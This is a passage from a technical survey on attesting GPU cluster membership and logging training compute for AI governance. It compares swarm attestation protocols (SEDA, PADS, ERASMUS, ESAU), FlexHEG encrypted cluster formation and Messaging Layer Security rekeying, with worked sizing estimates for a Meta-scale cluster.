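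Suppose that in a swarm of seven devices, device 1 has children 2 and 3, device 2 has children 4 and 5, and device 3 has children 6 and 7. If all are healthy, device 1 reports that 6 of 6 passed. If device 4 runs altered software, the report is 5 of 6. Suppose instead that device 2 moves out of range just after devices 4 and 5 have reported to it. Device 1 then receives only the report from device 3's branch, and it reports 3 of 3. The verifier rejects the swarm, although every device may be healthy. Devices 4 and 5 can't report through another neighbor because, to prevent double counting, a device refuses a second request with the same identifier.

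Asokan and colleagues treat a silent device as compromised because it isn't working correctly either way. They assume that links can change between rounds but not during one. For swarms that move faster, they suggest forwarding each report to the original parent through other devices. This creates more traffic and wouldn't help if the parent had failed.

The tree saves a great deal of computing because only the first device signs. On an 8 MHz processor, one digital signature takes an estimated 57 seconds, while a check with a shared key takes 48 milliseconds. In simulations with up to a million devices, the running time in tree-shaped networks grew logarithmically with the number of devices.

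### How much the verifier learns

SEDA's basic version gives the verifier only totals, without identifying individual devices. In *Lightweight Swarm Attestation*, Carpent, ElDefrawy and colleagues introduced the term "quality of swarm attestation" for the amount of detail in a result. The table applies their main levels of detail to a cluster of 98,000 GPUs. The sizes are rough estimates that exclude signatures, and the last column assumes that the operator has replaced a dead eight-GPU server with a registered spare.

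| Level | What the verifier receives | Approximate size | What the swap changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | One answer for the whole group | 1 bit | Nothing |
| Count | Number of devices that passed | 17 bits | Nothing |
| List | One bit for each registered device | 12 KB | Eight devices drop out and eight appear |
| List with topology | The list, plus each device's parent in the tree | 220 KB | The same, plus their places in the tree |

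More detail requires more traffic, which matters on a weak radio link. Carpent, ElDefrawy and colleagues designed two protocols. In the first, every report travels to the verifier separately, so a device near the verifier may have to forward a report for every other device. In the second, each parent merges its children's reports, which reduces traffic, but a broken link can lose the reports from a whole branch. They suggest asking for a yes or no until something fails, and only then for a list.

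An operator may object to the most detailed level. *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* (Sfyrakis and Gross, 2020) points out that a cloud provider may want to keep its network's layout secret from the customers who verify it. A list without topology would still reveal the swap.

### PADS: results that spread without a tree

Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues (2018), in *PADS*, do without parents and children. At a time that all devices calculate from a shared secret, each one checks its own software against a stored list of acceptable hashes. Protected hardware keeps malware from altering the check. The device records the result in two bits, 10 for healthy or 00 for compromised, and enters 11, meaning unknown, for every other device. The devices then broadcast their tables repeatedly. When device $i$ receives tables from its current neighbors $N_i$,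 it keeps the smallest value for each entry $k$:

$$x_i^{\text{new}}[k] = \min_{j \in N_i \cup \{i\}} x_j[k].$$

This example has five devices, A to E. D runs altered software and E is out of range. In the first exchange, A meets B and C meets D. Then the devices move, and A meets C while B meets D. Each cell below lists the entries for A, B, C, D and E in that order.

| Device | At the start | After the first exchange | After the second exchange |
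|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 11 11 11 11 | 10 10 11 11 11 | 10 10 10 00 11 |
| B | 11 10 11 11 11 | 10 10 11 11 11 | 10 10 10 00 11 |
| C | 11 11 10 11 11 | 11 11 10 00 11 | 10 10 10 00 11 |
| D | 11 11 11 00 11 | 11 11 10 00 11 | 10 10 10 00 11 |

All four tables now match, although no two devices stayed in contact. The verifier can learn from any healthy device that A, B and C are healthy, D is compromised and E is unknown. If E had come back into range earlier, its result would have spread in the same way. The verifier has to decide how to treat E, and a cautious one would assume it is compromised.

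Ambrosin and colleagues simulated networks of 128 to 16,384 devices. With 8,196 devices moving at random and broadcasting every half second, 95% of them held results for 95% of the reachable devices in less than 70 seconds. The tables grow with the network. One for 98,000 devices would be about 24.5 KB, which is negligible in a data center but would fill more than 190 frames on the simulated low-power radio.

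PADS handles absent devices better than changes in membership. Each device has a fixed position in the table, and Ambrosin and colleagues left the problem of devices joining or leaving after setup to future work. In the version they tested, all devices share one key, so anyone who extracted it from a single device could forge results for all the others. They accept this risk because they consider only software attacks, and they mention individual keys as a slower alternative. Individual keys would be essential in a training cluster, where the operator has physical access to every chip. NVIDIA's data-center GPUs already have them.

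### ERASMUS: a history for later collection

A device can also be out of contact when the verifier wants an answer. Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik (2017), in *ERASMUS*, deal with this by separating measurement from collection. Each device measures its memory on a schedule and stores the result until a verifier asks for it. A measurement at time $t$ is

$$M_t = \big\langle t,\; H(\text{mem}_t),\; \text{MAC}_K(t, H(\text{mem}_t)) \big\rangle.$$

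Here $H(\text{mem}_t)$ is a hash of the memory, and MAC is an authentication code computed with a key $K$ that the device shares with the verifier. The device has room for a fixed number of measurements and overwrites the oldest. If it measures every ten minutes and has room for 144, the verifier must collect at least once a day to get them all.

The device can store the measurements in ordinary memory. Malware could delete or change them, but deletions leave gaps in the schedule, and malware can't forge new measurements because only protected code can use the key. The device also needs a clock that software can't reset. Malware that arrives and leaves between two measurements goes undetected, so Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik suggest measuring at irregular intervals that the malware can't predict.

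The prototypes ran on two kinds of processor. On a 1 GHz board, measuring 10 MB of memory took 285.6 milliseconds, but sending stored measurements took 0.015 milliseconds. Devices in a moving swarm therefore need to stay connected only while they pass the stored measurements along.

This gives the verifier a history of each device but not of the group. If a GPU left a declared run and joined an undeclared one with the same software, its measurements would continue without a gap. The shared key is also a problem for treaty partners, because the verifier can compute the same codes as the device and so can't use them to prove anything to a third party. ERASMUS would also work with digital signatures, which avoid this problem but make each measurement slower.

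### ESAU: attestation through a cloud service

A more recent design, *ESAU* (Hsu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), lets a device owner have a cloud service do the checking without giving the service full control. Each device has a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores keys and records which software the device has loaded. The owner selects the devices and sends the service fresh random values. The service arranges the devices in a tree and sends each one an encrypted request. Each device computes an authentication tag over its firmware hash and waits a limited time for its children's answers. It then merges its tag with theirs into one tag of the same length and passes that up the tree with the firmware hashes. The service checks the merged tag and marks each device good or bad.

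The service can choose the tree, see the devices' addresses and firmware hashes, and store the results. It can't log in to a device on its own, because logging in also requires a secret that only the owner holds. It also doesn't learn the new key that the owner and device use to communicate after each round. The owner can check the service's result for a device by connecting to it, since a device whose software has changed can't produce the right key.

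Although the paper's title calls the service untrusted, Hsu and colleagues assume that it is "honest but curious": it follows the protocol but may try to misuse what it sees. They also exclude attacks that block messages. These assumptions are too generous for a cluster operator in the service's position, who might leave devices out or withhold requests.

On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer, one attestation took 529 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent on the TPM. Hsu and colleagues simulated a tree of 100,000 devices, and the total time was 3.2 seconds with two children per device and 1.7 seconds with eight. These figures look optimistic, because in a separate evaluation a single path of five levels took 5.3 seconds, longer than the simulated time for the whole two-child tree, which would have 17 levels.

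ESAU also assumes that the network doesn't change. If a child device doesn't respond, its parent reports without it. When the merged tag is wrong, the service can't easily tell which device caused the error. Hsu and colleagues recommend a round every 30 to 60 minutes, with devices checking themselves every few seconds in between. At the failure rate Meta reported, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would typically have two or three failures between rounds.

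### What carries over to GPU clusters

These protocols check which previously approved devices are healthy now. SEDA can admit new devices, but it relies on certificates from the operator, whom Asokan and colleagues assume to be trustworthy. A regulator would also need a reliable source for $s$, the number of devices. If the operator in the noon example swapped the dead server for a certified spare before the next round, SEDA would report the same totals as before. It also would not report chips that the operator never connected to the swarm.

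The protocols also do not preserve the order of past memberships. SEDA's devices delete the round's identifier when they finish, and a PADS table describes only one round. ERASMUS keeps old measurements for a while, but they do not record which other devices belonged to the group at the time. Preserving the order would require a link from each membership list to the next, as in the group-messaging protocol discussed later.

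Data centers also have less need to combine results. Their networks are fast and their processors can sign quickly, so every GPU could send its own signed report. Checking them need not take long either. Hsu and colleagues timed a signature check on a laptop at 0.07 milliseconds, using 1,024-bit RSA keys, which are now too weak for this purpose. At that speed, checking one signature from each of 98,000 GPUs would take about 7 seconds, or about 41 seconds if the verifier also checked the five certificates behind each signature. Stronger keys would take longer, but the verifier could divide the work among many processors.

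If a cluster did use a tree to collect evidence, a Merkle tree would suit a regulator better than SEDA's tree. SEDA reports totals instead of individual results, so the verifier has to trust each device that computed them. With a Merkle tree, the lead GPU of a replica could collect signed statements from all 8,192 members and send up only the root, and the regulator could later ask to see any statement.

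Two other ideas seem worth borrowing, the "unknown" entry in PADS and the schedule in ERASMUS. "Unknown" would fit a server that goes silent, because neither "healthy" nor "compromised" would describe it accurately. Following ERASMUS, GPUs could sign statements at fixed times and hand them over later, so that training wouldn't have to wait for the regulator. Each statement would also have to name the run and the current membership epoch.

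Some swarm protocols treat a device's absence as a possible sign of tampering. Sfyrakis and Gross describe DARPA, in which neighboring devices regularly exchange signals to show that they are present, assuming that an attacker has to take a device offline to tamper with it. In PASTA, which Banks and colleagues review, devices can leave between rounds, but one that stays away too long may lose its trusted status. An alarm for every absence would be useless in a large training cluster. PASTA's rule would be more practical, since a server that had been away for repair could attest again and return as a new entry.

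## FlexHEG: approving a cluster's communication graph and logging its compute

Swarm protocols can't detect a chip that the operator never connected. Encrypting all traffic in a training run, as O'Gara and colleagues suggest, would at least keep such a chip out of the run, and whoever controlled the keys would decide which chips could take part. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how large clusters could do this, and how the chips could also count the computation that went into a model.

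### A processor on the data path

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would add two parts to an AI chip. A guarantee processor monitors the chip, checks its activity against a set of rules and signs statements about the result. A secure enclosure surrounds the chip and the processor, and either shows signs of tampering or permanently disables the chip if someone breaks in.

The design most relevant to membership gives the guarantee processor control of an interlock, a component that all data and instructions must pass through to reach the chip. The interlock encrypts what leaves the enclosure and decrypts what arrives, so a verifier can treat the chip as a black box. Petrie and Aarne think outside developers could build an interlock soonest by modifying the network card, since current cards already encrypt traffic at up to 800 gigabits per second. But a network card handles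 only traffic between servers or racks, so the smallest unit it could admit or exclude would be a whole server. The examples below assume one interlock per GPU.

Nobody has built this system. In April 2026 Ansari rated it as plausible but without a working prototype, and noted that no published work had examined the overhead of passing all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne estimate that one part of that overhead, encrypting an H100's 900 gigabytes per second of NVLink traffic, would take about 3% of the chip's computing power at 75 operations per byte. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 10–13%, which suggests that this estimate may be too low, although dedicated hardware could reduce the loss.

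Sealed enclosures would also complicate repairs. For security, an enclosure should stay sealed once it is closed, which is easy if each holds one chip and technicians replace the whole unit. But in an enclosure around a rack of 72 GPUs, a GPU would fail about once a month, at the rate in Meta's Llama logs. Petrie and Aarne suggest sealing spare GPUs inside, just as a fixed set could include spares.

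### How a cluster forms

Petrie and Aarne call their procedure encrypted cluster formation. It has seven steps:

1. The operator declares a graph of the cluster, which gives each device's unique identifier and shows which devices may send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor reads the graph and lists the devices to which it needs to send data.
3. It sends this list to an outside governance system and asks for permission. The system returns an approval certificate and the recipients' public keys. It can also limit the bandwidth or the duration.
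4. The guarantee processor generates a random session key and loads it into the hardware that encrypts outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key with each recipient's public key and sends it to them.
6. The recipients decrypt the session key. They can also check that the sender has approval.
7. They load the key into the hardware that decrypts incoming data, and the training traffic can start.

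In a decentralized version, each guarantee processor carries out step 3 without an outsider by looking up the public keys in a local table, typically supplied by the chip manufacturer. If several countries monitored the manufacturing, each could publish its own table, and anyone could compare them.

Each device uses one session key for everything it sends, because AI chips often send the same data to many other chips. Suppose GPU A sends data to B and C. Both hold A's key, so an attacker who breaks into B can read what A sends to C and forge messages from A. Petrie and Aarne suggest that A occasionally sign a hash of its past messages with its private key, which would expose the forgeries but not the eavesdropping.

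Some network switches add up gradients that pass through them. These switches would need guarantee processors too, because they would have to decrypt the gradients before adding them. The communication graph would therefore include devices that a list of GPUs leaves out.

In a cluster like Meta's, each of 98,304 GPUs may exchange gradients with 11 partners in other replicas. That makes about 1.1 million permitted links, not counting those inside replicas. Storing these links as pairs of 16-byte identifiers would take about 35 megabytes.

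### What each version reveals

The choice in step 3 determines how much an outside verifier learns:

| Event | With outside approval | With a local table |
|---|---|---|
| The cluster forms | The verifier receives the devices' identifiers and permitted links before work starts | The verifier learns nothing unless the devices report later |
| A spare joins | The spare's identifier appears in a new request | The spare's key may already be in the table, so nobody outside has to know |
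| The verifier objects | It can refuse permission or let it expire | It can't intervene |
| The governance system fails | No new device can join | The cluster is unaffected |

Outside approval of the communication graph makes the membership list hard to falsify, because chips in an approved cluster can't exchange readable data with chips outside the graph. But the graph shows only which devices may communicate, not which ones do any training. It also omits any cluster made entirely of chips without FlexHEG hardware.

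A regulator with sales records could look for missing chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a data center operator could prove that all the chips it bought are connected to one another and that none have gone elsewhere. After a failure, the dead chips would be missing from the graph, and the operator would have to account for them. The paper adds that guarantee processors could verify that some chips were idle or offline. If an operator evicted a working GPU by mistake, the GPU's guarantee processor could therefore provide evidence that it did no other work, but a dead GPU could not provide that evidence.

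Either version could normally operate with a local table and require devices to submit signed reports afterward. The verifier would learn of changes only after they happened and could not prevent them. But an outage at the governance system would not delay repairs, and no foreign government could stop a cluster by withholding a signature. If several governments had to share control of approvals, they could use the rule that Petrie and Aarne propose for software updates, in which a chip accepts an update only with valid signatures from a set number of the authorized parties.

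The network industry is already standardizing something similar for its own purposes. Ultra Ethernet is a networking standard for AI clusters, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC* dates version 1.0 to June 2025. According to SemiAnalysis' *The New AI Networks*, the standard assigns each endpoint in a network card to one job, and endpoints can communicate only within their job. A trusted service creates and ends the jobs, and a job's traffic can be encrypted and its membership can change. An operator would normally run that service itself, so it is closer to the local table than to outside approval.

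### Replacing a server during a run

Encrypted cluster formation begins with a declared graph, but Petrie and Aarne do not explain how to change that graph during training. The procedure below is a suggested, untested extension of their protocol. It assumes that graph number 41 is in force when a server with eight GPUs fails in replica 0 of a cluster like Meta's.

1. **Remove the server.** The operator signs graph 42, which omits the eight GPUs and contains the hash of graph 41. It sends a copy to the governance system but doesn't wait for approval, since the new graph only takes permissions away.
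2. **Renew the keys.** Every GPU that sent data to one of the eight generates a new session key and distributes it to its remaining recipients.
3. **Confirm the renewal.** The guarantee processor of each of those GPUs signs a statement that it has stopped using the old key and has sent the new one only to devices in graph 42.
4. **Request the spare.** The operator submits graph 43, which adds the spare server's eight GPUs. The governance system checks their certificates and makes sure that they don't appear in another cluster's current graph.
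5. **Admit the spare.** The governance system signs graph 43. The spare's GPUs exchange session keys with their neighbors, and replica 0 rejoins at a recorded training step.

The healthy replicas already pause to drop their connections to replica 0, so they could change keys during that pause. The governance system could consider graph 43 during the ten minutes replica 0 needs for repairs. It would have to approve about 80 graphs a day.

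The second step affects more of the cluster than the failure does. The eight GPUs had up to 88 partners in the other 11 replicas, and each partner uses a single key for everything it sends. Each partner would therefore also have to send a new key to its neighbors in its own replica, where nothing had failed. Using a separate key for traffic between replicas would avoid this. Messaging Layer Security, the group-messaging protocol covered in the next section, renews keys more systematically.

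The signed statements prove that the removed GPUs can no longer read the traffic. A verifier would use graph 41 to list every GPU that had been allowed to send data to the eight, and check that each had signed. As with C8s certificates, this proof matters only if the operator lied about the failure. It also depends on the enclosures, because an attacker who had opened one of the remaining GPUs could pass the new keys to a removed one.

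After the renewal, the removed GPUs would still have what they had already received, including their part of the model. As in a fixed set, they could also keep working together, since they would still hold one another's keys. Petrie and colleagues point out that the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block a command to stop. They conclude that the only reliable way to switch a chip off remotely is to give it a license that expires. Approval certificates could also expire. If they lasted an hour, a removed server could keep operating for at most that long, and the governance system would have to renew about 27 certificates a second for a cluster of Meta's size. Using one certificate for the whole graph would reduce this to one renewal an hour, with the same risk from late renewals as an expiring fixed-set list.

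### One log entry for each session

To track computation as well as membership, Petrie and Aarne propose that each interlock keep a log of the floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI training, that could have influenced the data on its chip:

1. The chip powers off for long enough to lose any stored data and starts again.
2. Its interlock creates a new session identifier and sets the count for that session to zero.
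3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock attaches its entire log to the front.
4. The receiving interlock adds any sessions that are new to it. If it already has an entry for a session, it keeps the higher count.

If $L[s]$ is the count for session $s$ in the local log and $L'[s]$ is the count in the log that arrives, the rule is

$$L[s] \leftarrow \max\big(L[s],\, L'[s]\big), \qquad \text{total} = \sum_s L[s].$$

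The separate entries prevent double counting. In Petrie and Aarne's example, one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, the second would report 3,000, and the first would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, the first chip receives a log that lists 2,000 operations for the first chip and 1,000 for the second. It already has the first entry, so it adds only the second and gets the correct total of 3,000. Separate entries are essential in training because replicas exchange gradients at every step, and a single running total would roughly double each time.

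The log gives an upper limit on the computation behind a model, which suits a rule that limits the size of training runs. It is weaker evidence that a GPU contributed to the declared run, because the interlock counts everything its chip does during a session. A GPU that spent half its time on other work would still show a high count. But that other work would be hard to pass off as a small project, because its results would carry the log of the whole declared run unless the GPU powered off first.

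An operator could hide earlier computation in data from outside the cluster. It might stop a run just below the legal limit, save the model and load it again as "training data" with the count at zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the interlock log a hash of any outside data, and that an auditor confirm either where the data came from or that it is several months old. With a limit of $10^{26}$ operations and a delay of three months, reaching $10^{27}$ by repeated restarts would take at least 30 months.

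An honest operator can't wait three months to reload a checkpoint after a power failure. Data that leaves the cluster can carry a certificate with a signed copy of the log. If interlocks accepted this certificate when the checkpoint was reloaded, the run could continue from its previous compute count. When a single replica fails in Meta's system, the replica copies the model from healthy ones, so the log would arrive with the data.

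### How failures make the log grow

Each entry needs 16 bytes for the session identifier and 12 for the count. Petrie and Aarne calculate that a log for a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which they consider insignificant next to the gigabytes that chips normally exchange. This estimate assumes one session per chip. Every restart adds a new session, and the old entry must stay because the computation it records still contributed to the model.

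At 80 failures a day for 90 days, there would be 7,200 failures. If each one gives $n$ GPUs a new session, the log grows by

$$80 \times 90 \times n \times 28\ \text{bytes}.$$

| GPUs with a new session after each failure | Entries added in 90 days | Size |
|---|---|---|
| The failed server's 8 | 57,600 | 1.6 MB |
| A replica of 6,000 | 43.2 million | 1.2 GB |
| A replica of 8,192, as in Meta's test | 59.0 million | 1.65 GB |

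For comparison, the log of Meta's cluster would start at about 2.8 megabytes. Whether failures are a problem for the log therefore depends almost entirely on what counts as a restart. Meta's system restarts the training software on all GPUs in the affected replica, but the healthy ones don't need to power off. Their interlocks have already logged everything in their memory, so they could keep their sessions. If an operator used the healthy GPUs for another job during the repair, the log would include that work in the training run's total, making it too high.

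If whole replicas did get new sessions, sending the log would be a bigger problem than storing it. An 800-gigabit-per-second link takes about 17 milliseconds to carry a 1.65-gigabyte log, which would be tolerable once per step. But GPUs that share a layer of the model exchange data many times per step, and a GPU that sent 1,000 messages would spend more than 16 seconds of a 20-second step sending copies of the log. Entries for finished sessions never change, so interlocks could send those once and attach only the current entries to later messages.

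As Petrie and Aarne describe it, each entry contains a session identifier and a count. It also lacks the chip's permanent identifier, which a membership record would need. To find out which chips did the work, a verifier would need a signed statement from each interlock linking the session identifier to the permanent one. Adding a 16-byte device identifier to every entry would increase the largest log in the table to 2.6 gigabytes.

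### Folding closed epochs into a summary

The same growth occurs in other distributed systems. *Scalable Eventually Consistent Counters over Unreliable Networks* (Almeida and Baquero, 2013) studies counters for events such as page views, which many machines count at once. The simplest version has the same structure as the compute log, with one entry per machine, a merge that keeps the higher value and a total that adds the entries. According to the paper, this version becomes unmanageable because it keeps an entry for every machine that ever took part. In the paper's solution, a temporary machine transfers its count to a permanent one, and the other machines can then delete the temporary machine's entry. *Approaches to Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (2023) describes a simpler variant with two kinds of participants, permanent and temporary.

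Neither solution fits failed GPUs directly. Almeida and Baquero assume that a crashed machine will eventually recover with its stored data intact, but a failed GPU may never return to transfer its count. The surviving interlocks have copies of its last reported count, so they could close the entry for it.

One possibility is to do this at every failure, when the replicas already have to agree on a new membership. They could also agree on the final counts of the sessions that have ended. Each interlock would then replace those entries with one summary containing a 16-byte identifier, a 12-byte total and the 32-byte root of a Merkle tree of the deleted entries. After 90 days, the 7,200 summaries would take up 432 kilobytes, however many GPUs had restarted at each failure.

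Folding weakens protection against double counting. Suppose session A performed 300 operations and session B performed 200, and a summary replaces their entries with the total, 500. The operator then loads older data whose log still lists A with 300, along with session C with 100. An interlock with only the summary can't detect that A is already included, so it counts 900 operations instead of 600. To avoid the error, the interlock would need the original list or proof that A was on it. For a summary of 8,192 sessions, that proof takes 13 hashes, or 416 bytes.

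The partners also need to agree on the final counts, because if they folded different lists under the same identifier, their totals would disagree permanently. If a GPU fails partway through an exchange, one of its partners may have received a higher count than another. They would have to settle on the higher count before folding, and reject any separate entry for that session afterward.

A summary also omits how much each GPU did, so a regulator who suspected that a removed server had been working elsewhere could not tell when its count had stopped rising. The operator could keep the full lists on disk and produce them on request, and the regulator could use the Merkle root to detect any alteration. But the operator could falsely claim to have lost them. It is safer for the verifier to collect each list before the interlocks delete it. Even the largest log in the table would fit on an inexpensive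 memory stick, so summaries are needed only for the interlocks and the network.

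## Messaging Layer Security: signed membership changes with new keys

When someone leaves an encrypted group chat, their phone still holds the group's keys, much as a server removed from a FlexHEG cluster still holds its partners' session keys. Messaging Layer Security (MLS), which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as RFC 9420 in 2023, is a standard way to replace those keys. *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Protocol*, by Barnes, Beurdouche and colleagues, divides a group's life into numbered epochs. In each epoch a known set of devices shares a secret, and every membership change starts a new epoch with a new secret. A device can also start an epoch just to refresh its keys, so one membership epoch may contain several MLS epochs.

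MLS relies on an authentication service, which attests that a signature key belongs to a particular device, and a delivery service, which passes messages between devices. Its security depends on the authentication service being trustworthy, but largely not on the delivery service. In a training cluster, the operator would normally run both.

### Proposals and commits

A proposal describes a change, such as adding or removing a device, but has no effect by itself. A commit lists one or more proposals and puts them into effect. Any member can send either, unless the application restricts who may do so. A member can't complete its own removal, because a remaining member has to send the commit. This means a dead server can be removed even though it can't sign anything.

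The committer signs the commit with its own key. The signature also covers the group context, a summary of the epoch about to end. The context includes the group's identifier, the epoch number, a hash of the member tree and a hash of the group's history, so nobody can reuse the commit in another group or epoch. The other members check the signature, apply the changes and derive the new keys. They then check the confirmation tag, an authentication code the committer computed with a key from the new epoch. Each member computes the tag itself and rejects the commit if the two differ.

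### The ratchet tree

MLS arranges the members as the leaves of a binary tree, called a ratchet tree. This saves a committer from encrypting the new secret separately to every remaining member, which is slow in a large group. Each leaf has a key pair, and each node above it can have one too. Only members below a node can know its private key, so a committer can usually reach a whole branch with one encryption. To change the keys, the committer generates new ones for its own leaf and for every node between that leaf and the root. At each level, it encrypts the new secret to the neighboring branch.

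Suppose servers A, B, C and D form a group in epoch 7. C fails, and A sends one commit that removes C and adds a spare, E.

1. The members apply removals first. They blank C's leaf and the nodes above it, which are the right-hand node and the root.
2. E takes the leftmost empty leaf, which was C's.
3. A generates new keys for its own leaf, the left-hand node and the root. It encrypts the left-hand node's secret to B, and B derives the root's secret from it. Because the right-hand node is blank, A encrypts the root's secret directly to D.
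4. A sends E an encrypted welcome message with the secrets it needs for epoch 8.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch number | 7 | 8 |
| Leaves, left to right | A, B, C, D | A, B, E, D |
| Key above the left pair | $K_{AB}$ | New key, known to A and B |
| Key above the right pair | $K_{CD}$ | Blank until D or E sends a commit |
| Key at the root | $K_{ABCD}$ | New key, known to A, B, D and E |
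| Transcript hash | $c_7$ | $c_8$, which covers A's commit |

The keys for epoch 8 come from a one-way function $F$ of three inputs:

$$\text{joiner}_8 = F(\text{init}_7,\ \text{commit secret}_8,\ \text{context}_8).$$

C knows $\text{init}_7$ from its time in the group, but it can't read traffic from epoch 8 because it can't obtain the commit secret, which comes from the new root secret that A encrypted only for B, D and E. E receives $\text{joiner}_8$ but can't recover $\text{init}_7$ from it, so it can't read traffic from epoch 7.

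E now occupies the leaf that C had, so a record should identify servers by their signature keys rather than their leaf numbers.

### The transcript hashes

MLS links the commits with two running hashes. In simplified notation, for the commit that starts epoch $n$,

$$c_n = H(i_{n-1} \,\|\, \text{format}_n \,\|\, \text{content}_n \,\|\, \text{signature}_n), \qquad i_n = H(c_n \,\|\, \text{tag}_n).$$

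Barnes and colleagues call $c_n$ the confirmed transcript hash and $i_n$ the interim one. Each input prevents a different kind of tampering or disagreement:

| Input | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Previous interim hash $i_{n-1}$ | Altering, deleting or reordering earlier commits without changing every later hash |
| Format | Presenting an encrypted commit as an unencrypted one, or the reverse |
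| Content | Changing the group, epoch number, committer or list of proposals |
| Signature | Substituting a different signature on the same commit |
| Confirmation tag | Building a shared history on a commit for which members derived different keys |

MLS needs the second hash because the committer computes the tag from $c_n$, so the tag can't also be an input to $c_n$. In the example, $c_8$ covers $i_7$ and A's signed commit, and it becomes part of the group context for epoch 8.

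### Rekeying 12,250 servers

Meta's test cluster of about 98,000 GPUs had roughly 12,250 servers. Beurdouche, Rescorla and colleagues, in *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Architecture*, aim for groups of tens of thousands of members, so one leaf per server would be within the intended range. The tree would need 14 levels above the leaves, because $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ is too few and $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ is enough. With the algorithms that every MLS implementation must support, each level adds a 32-byte public key and about 80 bytes of encrypted secret. A commit in a tree without blanks would carry about

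$$14 \times (32 + 80) \approx 1{,}600\ \text{bytes}$$

of new key material.

Removals increase the number of encryptions a commit needs because they leave blank nodes. If a server in the other half of the tree fails and is removed, the committer can no longer reach that half with one encryption. It has to encrypt to each of the 13 intact branches around the gap, which raises the total from 14 encryptions to about 26. The blanks stay until a server below them sends a commit. If one coordinator sent every commit, then after a day with 80 replacements spread across the tree it would need roughly 600 encryptions, or about 48 kilobytes. In a new group where one server adds all the others, that server's next commit needs 12,249 encryptions, or almost a megabyte. The Stack's *RFC 9420 aka Messaging Layer Security (MLS)*, an overview by people who helped to design the protocol, therefore claims logarithmic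 scaling only after a warm-up period.

Even a megabyte is negligible in a data center. An operator could also keep the tree in good condition by having each spare add itself. MLS allows this through an external commit, which the newcomer sends and which generates new keys for the nodes above its leaf. If the newcomer takes the dead server's place, it fills in the blanks that the removal left. The removal would need its own commit first, so each replacement would take two epochs. At 80 failures a day, that would be 160 epochs a day, as many as the times a replica leaves or returns in Meta's system.

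### What an outsider can check

MLS proves membership to the group's members, and much of that proof depends on secrets that only they hold. Barnes and colleagues recommend encrypting proposals and commits but allow members to send them signed and unencrypted. An outsider who sees all the unencrypted changes can reconstruct the group's membership. This would compromise a chat group's privacy, but a regulator could use it to track the membership of a training cluster. The operator could give the regulator the full tree and a GroupInfo message, in which a member signs the current group context, and then forward each commit.

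| Evidence | Who can check it | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Committer's signature | Anyone with the tree and the group context | Which server's key signed the change |
| Tree hash | Anyone with the tree | The list of members in this epoch |
| Transcript hashes | Anyone with the commits and an earlier interim hash | No missing or altered commits since then |
| Membership tag on a commit | Members | The sender had the old epoch's secret |
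| Confirmation tag | Members | The committer derived the new epoch's secret |
| Encrypted path secrets | Members, each for its own part of the tree | The remaining members can follow the change |

The regulator could therefore verify a signed list and its history, but not whether the listed servers received or accepted the change. Beurdouche and colleagues warn of a similar gap for group members, who can't assume that a new device has really joined until it has contributed to the group's secret.

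The spare's own signature may also be weak evidence that it joined a particular group. A device usually joins through a key package that it signed and published before knowing which group would use it, so E's signature on that package would show only that E was available to join some group. An external commit is better evidence because the newcomer's signature also covers the group context of the epoch that is ending, which ties the commit to that group and that point in its history. Without an external commit, a regulator could require each new server to refresh its leaf soon after joining, since the signature on a refreshed leaf covers the group's identifier.

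The regulator could become a member and check the tags itself. The operator would then have to encrypt the training traffic with separate keys to keep the regulator from reading it. As with the shared keys in ERASMUS, the tags still wouldn't convince a treaty partner, because the regulator could have created them itself.

MLS also lets a group name outsiders who may send signed proposals. A regulator named this way could propose adding each spare, and the servers could refuse any spare it hadn't proposed. This would work like outside approval in FlexHEG. The regulator could also propose removals, but a member would still have to commit them, and other members accept a commit even if it leaves out a valid proposal.

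As in FlexHEG, the new keys exclude a removed server only if the remaining servers keep them secret. Members of a chat usually have a reason to do so, but an operator who owns every server may not. Beurdouche and colleagues place physical attacks outside the threat model, so a cluster would need protected hardware to hold the keys.

### One order of commits, and how it can fork

Suppose A and D both notice C's failure in epoch 7. A sends a commit that replaces C with E, and D sends one that replaces C with F. Both are valid, but each applies only to epoch 7, so the members can apply only one. Barnes and colleagues require every application to have a way to choose. A central delivery service can order the commits, and the members accept the first valid one. Without a central service, members can wait briefly for competing commits and use a fixed rule to choose one. Meta's replicas already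 agree on membership through a consensus service, which could also order the commits.

A dishonest delivery service can't forge a commit, but it can send different commits to different members. If it sends A's commit to A and B, and D's commit only to D, the group forks. Both branches have the same group identifier and epoch number, and both still list A, B and D as members. According to Beurdouche and colleagues, members can detect such a split only by comparing information outside the delivery service, such as the epoch authenticator, a value they derive from the epoch's secret. Outside verifiers don't have that secret, but they could compare epoch numbers and transcript hashes, and would find two different hashes for epoch 8.

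This kind of fork is especially awkward for attestation because it can happen even when every server follows the protocol. A and D each signed only one commit, and an operator running the delivery service caused the fork by sending different commits to different servers. Sealed hardware that refuses to sign two commits for the same epoch therefore wouldn't prevent it.

A possible remedy is to require signed acknowledgments from more than half of the old members before an epoch counts. If protected software let each server acknowledge only one commit per epoch, two conflicting commits couldn't both get a majority. MLS has no such rule, though Barnes and colleagues suggest acknowledgments for another problem, in which a malicious member locks some members out by sending mismatched secrets to different parts of the tree. To confirm that a commit is sound, the group needs an acknowledgment from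 one member in each branch of the tree that receives a new secret. That is about 14 acknowledgments in this cluster, far too few to rule out a fork. The Confidential Consortium Framework, covered next, instead records changes in a ledger whose order outsiders can check.

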